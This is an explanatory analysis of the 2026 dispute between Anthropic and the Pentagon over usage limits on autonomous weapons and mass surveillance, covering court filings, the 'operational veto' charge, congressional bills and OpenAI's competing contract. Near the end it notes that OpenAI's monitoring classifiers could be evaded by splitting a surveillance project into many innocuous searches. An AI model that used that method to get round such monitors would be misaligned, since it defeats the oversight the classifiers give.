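Michael made the charge part of the official case for the designation in his March 2 memorandum, writing that Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto". He said the risk had increased during the talks when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asserted that it should have "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He also accused Anthropic of becoming hostile in the press and of questioning the use of Claude during active military operations.

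A veto would let Anthropic stop a mission by objecting, while an approval role would make the mission wait until the company agreed, so even a failure to respond could stop it. A ban on a category of use is neither of these, since it applies equally to every mission and requires no action from Anthropic. The Pentagon therefore needed evidence of something beyond the limits themselves to support the accusation.

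Lin found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had tried to restrict operational decisions except through its usage policy. Michael gave no reasons in the memorandum and explained himself only after Anthropic sued, in declarations to the California court on March 17 and 24. He relied on a meeting in December and a question from an Anthropic executive.

### The December 4 meeting

In the March 24 declaration, Michael wrote that "approval role" referred to a negotiating meeting on December 4, 2025. According to him, Anthropic's leaders said at the meeting that the Pentagon would have to "call Anthropic in real time" to get authorization for an exception to one of the red lines.

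The remark may have come up in the exchange about incoming hypersonic missiles that, according to Albergotti, outraged Michael that month. If Amodei answered that the Pentagon should call, Michael's reaction is easy to understand, because a missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers 1,000 kilometers in about ten minutes, and officers would need that time to track it and fire.

Anthropic denies that it wanted a say in military operations. It told the D.C. Circuit that it never asked for one during the talks, and it offered to rule one out in the contract. *Anthropic vs DoW 6: The Court Rules*, another LessWrong post, quotes the proposed clause, in which Anthropic would have acknowledged that the license did not give it "any right to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making".

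These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Anthropic's leaders could have offered to relax a limit in an emergency if the military phoned them, and Michael could have heard this as a demand for control. Lin interpreted Michael's declaration roughly this way, writing that it referred to "Anthropic's offer to permit an exception".

Even as a concession, the arrangement would have given Anthropic more of a say in operations than an absolute ban would. Under a ban, officers know in advance that they cannot let Claude run a weapon by itself, and they can prepare another system. If they can ask for exceptions, they may plan to use Claude and then depend on whoever at Anthropic takes their call. If Michael's account is accurate, "approval role" fairly describes what the company proposed for those exceptional cases.

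There is little evidence, however, that Anthropic insisted on the arrangement. For the remark, Lin cited only a declaration that Michael himself wrote more than three months after the meeting, while defending a lawsuit. A right to approve exceptions during operations would also have been hard to reconcile with the clause disclaiming a veto. By late February, Anthropic was reportedly saying that the military could use its models for missile defense, and if the contract allowed that in advance, nobody would have to call the company for approval.

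On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close". This also counts against the accusation, since he is unlikely to have written that to a company that was still demanding a place in the chain of command.

### The question about an operation

Michael's other example took place during a military operation. In his March 17 declaration, he wrote that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned whether it was proper to use Claude in the operation. The executive made the comment to a contractor that supplies the Pentagon with operational software.

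The government has declined to discuss the details publicly, but press reports link the episode to the January 2026 American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *When the court said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Foreign Policy as reporting that the military used Claude in the raid through Palantir, and that an incident with an Anthropic employee then led to the escalation. *In Claude We Trust?*, from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank that supports the Pentagon in the case, relays reports that Anthropic had not known about Claude's role and believed this use might have violated the terms of service.

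If the operation was the Maduro raid, neither limit seems to apply, because American troops carried it out and it took place abroad. But the usage policy still contained other restrictions in January, and the executive may have had one in mind.

At a hearing on July 30, Lin asked James Harlow, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon, what the executive had asked. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, paraphrased the exchange live for Lawfare, a national security law site. Harlow said the wording was not suitable for the public record, but that the executive had asked whether it was right to use Anthropic's technology in an ongoing operation.

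Lin asked whether the executive could simply have been asking if Claude suited the situation. Harlow said the record ruled that out. He said the question had worried the contractor, and that no company executive should be questioning how and why the military uses a product. He thought the question pointed to a "corporate moral judgment" that Anthropic might build into a future model.

Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, answered that one executive had raised a question with a third party and that there was no evidence anyone had tried to interfere. He said the company's leaders had met Hegseth in person and assured him they had no interest in interfering in operations.

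In her August order, Lin rejected Harlow's reading of the record. She wrote that the record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude could do the task, had moral or legal objections, or was worried about something else. Michael had not identified anything Anthropic did to stop the use. The government also did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use.

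The D.C. Circuit appears to have described the same episode. It wrote that a dispute over whether the contract's prohibitions covered an overseas operation left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, in which he wrote that the contract "clearly permitted" the use. If the contract was clear, the limits were not the problem, and the Pentagon must have been worried that someone at Anthropic disapproved of a use the company had already agreed to.

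A supplier has ordinary reasons to ask the question, though Harlow suggested at the hearing that merely asking it was suspicious. Asking a contractor is one of Anthropic's few ways to learn whether the Pentagon is following the contract. The company might also want to know whether people are relying on Claude for a task it does badly. But officers in the middle of a raid cannot know why Anthropic is asking, and a question about whether a use is proper sounds like the start of an objection.

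The executive's motive also affects how much weight Amodei's February statement deserves. If the executive was expressing disapproval, someone senior at Anthropic had come close to objecting to a particular operation. Amodei could still truthfully say the company had not objected, because he had told the Pentagon so himself.

The Pentagon began demanding "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025, before the raid on Venezuela, so the executive's question did not start the conflict over the limits.

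### The Minab school strike

The mistaken American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, was a harder test of Anthropic's position. In June 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike, and that such use would not have crossed the company's limits.

Both remarks fit the way Anthropic set up its work for the Pentagon. The company could not see what the military did with Claude. If an officer approved the target, the weapons limit allowed Claude to help choose it, even though the result was a disaster, because the limit covers who makes the decision and not whether the decision is good.

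If Anthropic had wanted a say in military operations, the strike would have been an obvious occasion to ask for one. Amodei had a legal reason not to ask for one in June, when both lawsuits were pending. But his answer was uncomfortable for a company that presents itself as unusually careful, because it meant that Claude could contribute to the deaths of children without anyone breaking the contract.

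Staying out of operations also makes it harder for Anthropic to learn from mistakes. If Claude had passed on the outdated data that reportedly led to the strike and hadn't warned that it might be old, Anthropic's engineers would want to know so they could train the next version to check. They would find out only if the Pentagon or a contractor told them. Amodei based his case against autonomous weapons partly on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, but the company may never hear about some of the most serious failures.

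### Who decides what the limits cover?

Anthropic's distinction between usage areas and operational decisions is easy to apply when a use is clearly on one side of a limit. For example, an officer can tell without advice that Claude may summarize intelligence reports. The distinction is harder to apply when circumstances change during a mission.

Suppose 20 drones use Claude to identify targets, and an officer approves each attack. Halfway through the mission, the enemy jams the radio link. The drones can return to base or choose the remaining targets themselves. Anthropic wrote its limit long before the mission, but someone must now decide whether that limit allows the drones to continue. The officer might argue that a human already made the decision by sending the drones to attack a particular group of vehicles. Anthropic might answer that nobody approved the remaining attacks. A well-prepared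 unit would settle this before takeoff, but it would still have to interpret the contract.

The surveillance limit can raise the same problem. Suppose that after an attack on a military base in Ohio, investigators wanted Claude to search purchased location records for all 40,000 phones that came within a mile of the gate that week. The investigators could say they were looking for a few attackers they had not yet identified, while Anthropic could say they were searching the movements of 40,000 people, nearly all of them innocent. Anthropic never specified how many people would make surveillance "mass", and the investigators might need an answer within hours.

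Anthropic's influence in such cases depends on who has the right to interpret the limit. The table compares the arrangement that was in force with two that came up in the talks.

| Arrangement | Status | Who decides during an operation | What Anthropic can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two limits, no exceptions | How the limits worked in practice | Officers and their lawyers | Complain afterward, go to court or decline to supply another model |
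| Two limits, with exceptions by phone | Anthropic's proposal in December 2025, according to Michael | Anthropic, if officers want an exception | Allow or refuse the exception |
| All lawful uses | The Pentagon's demand | Officers and their lawyers | Decline future business |

When the Pentagon interprets the limits, Anthropic stays out of operations, but the limits are weaker. An official could decide that searching 40,000 phones was not "mass" surveillance, and Anthropic would probably never hear about it. The company worked under this arrangement for about a year, which suggests it was not seeking control over missions. If Anthropic had insisted on interpreting the limits itself, the limits would have protected people better, but the Pentagon would have been right to say that a company was taking part in operational decisions.

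### The case for calling the limits a veto

The Pentagon can argue that the limits could affect operations without proving that Anthropic wanted to choose targets. A commander may plan a mission around Claude, discover that a limit forbids part of the plan, and have no other tool ready, so the limit would stop the mission. This was a realistic concern in early 2026 because the Pentagon relied heavily on one model, which Michael later called a mistake. Officers unsure what a limit means might also avoid uses that it allows.

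America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes a similar argument. The institute, which filed the only outside brief in Washington supporting the government, says a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. It also argues that decisions about war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the public, because voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president who misuses the military.

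Anthropic might also add new limits. At the May hearing in Washington, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", Axios reported. Harlow told Lin in July that Anthropic could adopt new policies and build them into its next model, perhaps without telling the Pentagon. A commander who relies on Claude today cannot be certain what Anthropic will find unacceptable next year. But during the talks Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and defended the same two throughout.

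The D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the Section 4713 designation. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche then wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Amodei had written much the same in March. The two men disagree about whether a company takes operational control when it refuses to supply its product for certain purposes.

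### The case against

Anthropic can answer that refusing to supply a tool is different from forbidding a mission. The Pentagon could still carry out a lawful autonomous attack with other software, and Anthropic repeatedly told it that it could choose another supplier. The clause Anthropic offered fits this distinction, because it would have given the company no veto over the attack without giving the Pentagon a right to use Claude for it.

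Amodei also knew of no mission that the limits had obstructed, and the refusals at the CDC probably had nothing to do with either limit. But this record covers only a short period, and the Pentagon says it had no plans to use Claude for the two forbidden purposes. The record is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a war in which commanders wanted to use Claude for either purpose.

Taken literally, the Pentagon's argument would also turn many ordinary contract terms into vetoes. Judge Henderson raised a related concern in her dissent from the September ruling, objecting that the majority's reading made a contractor a certain danger if it was merely "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. Her dissent is quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association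 that supported Anthropic in the case.

Some restrictions on military equipment leave the user more room for judgment than Anthropic's did. For example, a helicopter's manufacturer may set a maximum load, but a pilot evacuating wounded soldiers can decide to exceed it without consulting the company. Anthropic's written limits did not let the military make exceptions in emergencies. If Michael's account is right, Anthropic tried to provide for emergency exceptions in December but kept the final decision for itself.

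A contract could instead have let a senior officer override a limit in an emergency and inform Anthropic afterward. The company could not then have delayed a mission, and it would have learned about uses it could not otherwise see. But the Pentagon would have decided what counted as an emergency. That might have been acceptable for shooting down missiles, when there is no time for discussion. It would have been riskier for surveillance, because officials could declare an emergency, make profiles, and keep them long after the emergency ended.

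## Why did the Pentagon insist on "all lawful uses"?

The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law already limit how the military uses force, so a supplier should not add its own limits. Hegseth made this a rule for every AI supplier on January 9, 2026, while his department was still negotiating with Anthropic. Many of Anthropic's defenders agreed that lawmakers should set the limits, but by early December Congress still had not passed a law aimed at either of the two disputed uses of military AI.

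### Hegseth's January 9 memorandum

The Department of War (2026) set out the "all lawful uses" rule in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum from Hegseth to senior leaders. According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, it was one of three coordinated memoranda issued the same day, and Hegseth followed them with a speech on January 12.

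Hegseth ordered seven projects to lead the shift to an "AI-first" military. One, GenAI.mil, was to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. Another, Agent Network, was to develop AI agents that help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

Under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, or until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into any Pentagon contract for AI services. In the same paragraph he rejected models with "ideological 'tuning'" and wrote that diversity programs had no place in the department. He seems to have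 seen a supplier's usage policy more as politics than as advice about safety.

The order covers many contracts, probably including those for data platforms in which a language model is a small part of the price. Hegseth did not specify whether officials had to reopen existing contracts, but the Pentagon had already told Anthropic that the clause would apply to those too. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the version the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic would also have let the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors use Claude for every lawful purpose.

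Hegseth gave no separate argument for the clause in the memorandum, which is mostly about speed. He described military AI as a race with America's adversaries and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting a model to reliably do what people intend, so Hegseth was weighing much the same danger that Amodei raised about autonomous weapons, but he reached the opposite conclusion. He also wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, which would be difficult if lawyers had to study a new usage policy each time.

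The memorandum also weakened one of the Pentagon's assurances. Officials had said a contractual limit on autonomous weapons was unnecessary because internal policy already governed them. But Hegseth told Michael's office to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not found in a statute, including that policy, Directive 3000.09. The board may never waive the directive, but a supplier reading the memorandum had reason to wonder how long the policy would last.

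The Pentagon had been asking Anthropic for "all lawful uses" since the autumn, so the dispute predated the memorandum. But the memorandum left Michael less room to compromise, because any exception for Anthropic would now depart from a written order by his boss. He still kept exchanging drafts with Amodei for almost two more months.

### Who should set limits on force?

In his February 27 post, Hegseth wrote that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, made a similar argument the day after Lin's August ruling, saying that the people "most accountable to the American people" should define the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations".

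This argument applies even if Anthropic's limits are wise. Another supplier with valuable business in China could forbid the military to use its model in defending Taiwan. Many people who like Anthropic's limits would be appalled, but they would have trouble explaining why Anthropic may restrict lawful operations and that supplier may not. "All lawful uses" avoids this problem by applying one standard to every supplier.

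The argument's weakness is that the law barely restricts some uses of AI, the clearest example being the purchase and analysis of Americans' location records. Where the law doesn't address a use, "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to Pentagon officials, and elected lawmakers may never consider it. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, told an Armed Services Committee hearing that "we have really no guidelines for you all, really no law" on the use of AI, as quoted in Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. She was exaggerating, since the Constitution and the law of war still apply, but she was right that Congress had written few rules specifically for AI.

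Thirty-five people took a position between the two sides in an open letter of March 5, which appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026). They told the leaders of both armed services committees that defining and enforcing the red lines should be up to Congress, "not the outcome of a contract dispute". The signers included Michael Hayden, a retired Air Force general and former director of the CIA, the former Navy secretaries Richard Danzig and Carlos Del Toro, and the president of a teachers' union.

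The signers therefore accepted much of Hegseth's principle. They objected to him punishing a company for keeping its safeguards when Congress had not acted. They also wrote that both limits "command broad support among the American public" and have backers in both parties. The letter cites no polls, but if they are right, Anthropic was hardly imposing a fringe ideology.

The two sides disagree about what should happen until Congress decides. Hegseth thought the president and his appointees should be free to act as they choose within existing law. Anthropic thought a supplier could insist on its own terms, as in any other sale, and lose the contract if the buyer would not accept them.

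### Can commanders rely on the tool?

The Pentagon also made the practical argument that officers need to know what they may do with their equipment long before a battle, because they build plans and train people around it. In April, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that the military "needs full access" to Anthropic's models if it integrates them into sensitive systems, according to Fox News (2026). Thayer criticized Lin for giving too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an important supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

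Under "all lawful uses", officers would only have to ask whether a plan was legal, a question military lawyers already answer every day. Under Anthropic's terms, they would also have to ask whether a search counted as "mass" surveillance, which Anthropic never defined. This is a good argument for clearer limits but a weaker one for having none, because the law can be just as vague. The Pentagon chose not to define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that its own directive requires.

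A contract that lets the military use Claude to choose targets also doesn't ensure that Claude will choose the right ones. Anthropic's usage policy describes the forbidden uses as those "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". A manufacturer usually knows more than its customers about how its product fails, and a commander is better off learning about a weakness before a battle.

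That defense works much better for the weapons limit than for the surveillance limit. Anthropic's main worry about surveillance was that Claude would be too good at it, so the company could not simply call it unfit for the work. Anthropic was refusing the work on principle, and its best defense is that a business may choose what work it does.

The limits had also been in place for about two years, by Lin's count, without causing the Pentagon obvious trouble, and the government consistently praised Claude during that time. The Pentagon might answer that its plans had changed. Analysts who use a chatbot to summarize reports will rarely run into either limit, but AI agents that help carry out attacks could run into the weapons limit often.

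That answer is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's public statements. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If he meant it, the Pentagon was probably more concerned about setting a precedent than about these two uses. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, but they might have started to if Anthropic had won an exception.

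### One supplier's terms inside a larger system

Military software often combines products from many companies, and a restriction on one of them can limit the whole system. Suppose a targeting system uses one company's maps, another's translation software, and Claude to analyze reports. If the Pentagon wanted the system to attack without human approval, it would have to remove Claude or keep requiring approval, even if the other companies had no objection. If ten suppliers each added their own terms, officers might struggle to keep track of the rules.

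The Pentagon had accepted this problem when it began using Claude through other companies' platforms. The "any lawful use" clause would solve it by requiring the main contractor to find suppliers without such restrictions.

In the California case, Justice Department lawyers defended the supply chain designation by arguing that the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing powers were not enough to deal with the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this concern in his memorandum and that existing rules seemed to cover it. For example, contractors generally may not sign a subcontract worth more than $45,000 with a company that the government has suspended or banned from federal contracts.

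Her example only partly answers the government's argument, because the rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include the ordinary version of Claude, and the government would first have to start proceedings against Anthropic. But the Pentagon could also have used its contracts with Palantir and its other main contractors to bar them from using Claude in Pentagon systems.

### Declining the business, or changing suppliers

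Thayer accepted that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but he objected to Anthropic enjoying the benefits of being "embedded in military systems" while keeping what he saw as a private veto. Anthropic did gain money and prestige from its military work, and by early 2026 the Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately. But the limits had been in Anthropic's usage policy from the start, when the Pentagon could easily have picked another model.

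Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. According to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the Pentagon invoked a rarely used supply chain law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Switching should have been easier because Hegseth himself had told program managers in a January memorandum to build AI systems with components they could replace "at commercial velocity".

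The Pentagon took about seven months to move its classified work off Claude. During a war with Iran, that was a serious inconvenience and a good reason not to depend on one supplier again. But it does not explain why the Pentagon needed to label Anthropic a security risk, because replacing Claude took the same work with or without the label.

Four technology trade associations warned that the label could drive other companies away from government work. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), they told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a national security finding, and that companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. The Pentagon should care because Hegseth's plan depends on companies selling it their newest models. But the associations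 were speaking for businesses with an interest in keeping their own terms, and at least one company, OpenAI, was still willing to sign a Pentagon deal.

Some former military leaders did not side with Hegseth. An April 8 order from the D.C. Circuit (2026) lists a brief from former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Their brief evidently did not support the government, since the America First Policy Institute says it filed the only one that did. The 17 former officials who backed Anthropic's request for a rehearing in October, like the trade associations, feared for other contractors.

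### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Hegseth's threat of February 24 to use the Defense Production Act would have taken away Anthropic's choice to decline.

Congress passed the act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to help the government get weapons and materials quickly. It lets the president require a company to accept a contract needed for national defense and fill it before other customers' orders. The government still has to pay. A company that willfully refuses commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine. The Pentagon routinely uses these powers to have its orders filled first, and in 2020 Trump used the act to push General Motors to make ventilators for COVID-19 patients.

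The act is well suited to cases where a company has the right product but wants to serve another customer first. But Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the Pentagon, which wanted different terms. Federal rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term, since it had never offered anyone a model without one.

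The government could have replied that the act also lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense, which could include a condition that no usage policy applies. It could have added that Anthropic would not have had to build anything new, because the two limits in Claude Gov were only contractual. The government's case would have been harder if the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks, because that would look more like ordering a different product. No court has decided these questions, because Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk instead of using the act.

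Amodei said publicly on February 26 that the two threats contradicted each other, and Lin later agreed. The government would have had to treat Anthropic as essential to national security to use the act, but it had to find that Anthropic endangered national security to make the designation.

The two claims could both be true, since a supplier can be dangerous precisely because the military cannot do without it. But Hegseth's proposed remedy makes that explanation hard to believe. The government later said it feared that Anthropic would deliver a sabotaged version of Claude. If Hegseth had that fear in February, forcing an angry Anthropic to keep delivering new models would have been reckless. He also praised Claude at the same meeting without suggesting that it was insecure.

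The threat also weakens the argument that Anthropic was free to turn down the Pentagon's business. Thayer's version of the Pentagon's case accepts that a company may do so, which is more reasonable than the position Hegseth took that day.

### What Congress has proposed

Slotkin introduced the first major bill on March 17, less than two weeks after the designation took effect. Her AI Guardrails Act would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization and from using AI for domestic mass surveillance or to launch nuclear weapons, according to QOSHE's *Slotkin introduces bill limiting Pentagon AI use* (2026). The Pentagon would also need a legal basis specific to the individual before using AI to monitor people in the United States, according to a summary in congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. The bill is more flexible than Anthropic's written limits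 because it allows temporary waivers.

Several other Democrats followed in June. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would forbid AI surveillance of Americans and most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. The bill would also bar the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets. Adam Schiff introduced another bill, and Mark Kelly introduced one with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. None of these bills had become law by early December.

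The proposal that has advanced furthest came from Jack Reed and Chris Coons, senior Democrats on the Senate's defense committees. In June the Armed Services Committee put most of it, along with large parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill, into the annual defense authorization bill, which sets military policy for the coming year. Republicans control the committee, so writing limits into law had some support in both parties.

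The Senate text would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard and the existing review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The text would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

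Under Kelly's part of the text, the Pentagon could no longer drop the human judgment requirement without going back to Congress. The Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the provision would prevent the Pentagon from removing humans from the kill chain, effectively overriding Trump's June 5 order to revise Directive 3000.09. That probably overstates its effect, because the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous and AI systems, and the current directive already lets some weapons select their own targets.

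The proposed law comes fairly close to Anthropic's weapons limit. It would seem to prohibit a drone that nobody could supervise or stop, but not a weapon with an operator watching. A drone that loses radio contact mid-mission is harder to classify, because its designers may have provided for supervision that is no longer possible. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

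Surveillance gets much less attention. The Arms Control Association found the committee's protections less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. If the text became law as written, it might settle much of the argument over autonomous weapons but leave the issue of bulk commercial data largely as it was in February.

| Proposal | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance | Status in early December 2026 |
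|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | No killing without human authorization, with temporary waivers | Bans mass surveillance with AI | Not law |
| Gillibrand's bill | Bans most fully autonomous weapons | Bans AI surveillance of Americans | Not law |
| Reed–Coons bill | Requires human judgment and supervision | Less specific | Mostly in the Senate defense bill |
| Kelly–Subramanyam bill | Writes Directive 3000.09 into law | Little carried into the Senate text | Partly in the Senate defense bill |

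The committee approved the whole defense bill 18–9, with Slotkin and Kelly voting against it. Kelly cited its $1.15 trillion price, while Slotkin objected that it provided that much money without doing anything about the war in Iran. In *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026), she nevertheless took credit for the "first-ever guardrails" on the Pentagon's use of AI.

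Representative Valerie Foushee proposed a House amendment on the risks of AI in weapons and domestic surveillance. Her text, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), refers to weapons that engage targets "without meaningful human control" and to AI monitoring that raises Fourth Amendment questions. The House passed its version of the defense bill 216 to 212 on July 22, according to FOX 9's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026).

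The Senate moved more slowly. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with the committee's version, the only Senate version then available. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged lawmakers to include strong AI limits in the final text. Congress had not completed the bill by early December. If the limits become law, they will bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it uses, and a contract for "all lawful uses" will no longer permit anything they prohibit.

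## What terms did other AI companies accept?

Between February and April 2026, xAI, OpenAI and Google each accepted a version of "all lawful uses" for classified work. OpenAI and Google also obtained wording on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, but the public parts leave the Pentagon more freedom than Anthropic's two limits did. If xAI's agreement contains any limits, they are not public.

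### The agreement OpenAI announced on February 27

Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, announced a deal with the Pentagon a few hours after Hegseth's post excluding Anthropic. The next day, OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

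The contract itself is more permissive than this list. It lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause applies only if another rule requires human control, whereas Anthropic's limit forbids fully autonomous weapons even if other rules allow them.

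Few rules require human control of autonomous weapons. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgment but lets some weapons choose their own targets. OpenAI's clause would therefore seem to allow a weapon that had passed the Pentagon's senior reviews, even if no human approved its attacks. The contract also requires rigorous testing of AI in "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", which would be odd if it banned all such uses.

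Altman wrote on X that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon included "human responsibility for the use of force". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* noted that this stopped short of Anthropic's ban and closely followed existing Pentagon policy.

The original surveillance clause also relied mostly on existing rules. It required the Pentagon to handle "private information" in line with the Fourth Amendment, the main intelligence laws and its own directives. It also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of such information about Americans, which seems to permit monitoring under almost any constraint. The term "private information" might not cover a data broker's records of where people shop.

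### Would the terms survive a change in the law?

OpenAI says the Pentagon must keep to today's surveillance and weapons standards even if it later loosens them, because the contract refers to those rules "as they exist today". If that is right, OpenAI has solved one of the main problems with "all lawful uses".

The published text supports this only in part. It cites Directive 3000.09 by date, January 25, 2023, but it does so in the sentence about testing. The ban on independently directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date, which a court could read as whatever policy is in force at the time. The years given for the surveillance laws, such as 1978 for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, are part of the laws' names. Congress has amended that act many times, and added Section 702 in 2008.

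In June, Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09, which could lead to a dispute over which version governs OpenAI's model. If the Pentagon relaxed the directive's requirements for human judgment, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 version still applied, and the Pentagon could cite the undated clause to argue otherwise. Anthropic's limits avoid this dispute because they do not depend on any law or directive.

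### The amendment of March 2

OpenAI's critics quickly noticed the gap in the surveillance clause. Altman went back to Michael to rework it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and on March 2 the company published two new sentences. The first bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data it has bought.

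OpenAI's official explanation was that it wanted to make its principles "as clear as possible", since the Pentagon already shared them. Altman wrote to employees that the company should not have rushed the announcement and that, although it had been trying to calm the dispute, the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". A Pentagon official told Axios that the change proved the quarrel with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

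The amendment is the strongest limit in OpenAI's published terms. It goes further than Anthropic's limit in one respect, because it omits the word "mass" and so could protect a single person. It also covers commercial data, reportedly the issue over which Anthropic's talks had collapsed three days earlier.

But the first sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws". An official could read those words as permitting any lawful surveillance, which would leave the ban with almost no effect. The second sentence weakens that reading because it restricts the use of purchased personal data, which the government considers lawful to buy.

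The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" create a bigger gap. Suppose a military unit buys location records for a whole city and asks ChatGPT which phones regularly visit a foreign consulate. The model would have to process the movements of hundreds of thousands of Americans, but the unit could say it was looking for foreign agents and not deliberately tracking anyone else. A ban on analyzing bulk data, which Anthropic reportedly wanted, would forbid the search. Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon's AI contracts allow this kind of "incidental, non-targeted surveillance".

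OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. That excludes some of the likeliest users for now, but not US Special Operations Command, which has reportedly bought location data and is a combat command rather than an intelligence agency.

### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's because they do not depend on the contract alone. It calls its technical protections a "safety stack". The Pentagon gets models with their safety training intact, and OpenAI runs and updates classifiers, which are programs that check how people use a model and can flag or block forbidden requests. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work with the government's users.

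Under the terms OpenAI accepted, its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI says its system therefore could not power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need a model on board.

This would give OpenAI much more information than Anthropic had about how the Pentagon used its model. OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If an analyst asked for a profile of every adult in a city, a classifier might catch the request.

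Classifiers are less useful when a request looks harmless. Like Claude, a classifier may be unable to tell whether an officer will check an answer before a weapon fires. An analyst could also divide a surveillance project into hundreds of ordinary searches.

Keeping the model in the cloud is a better safeguard against autonomous drones than against some other systems, because a drone that loses its radio link also loses the model. A missile battery can connect to a data center by cable, and a program in the cloud can choose targets and send them to other weapons. OpenAI's claim that autonomous weapons require a model on board is therefore too broad, although it is probably right about drones deep in enemy territory.

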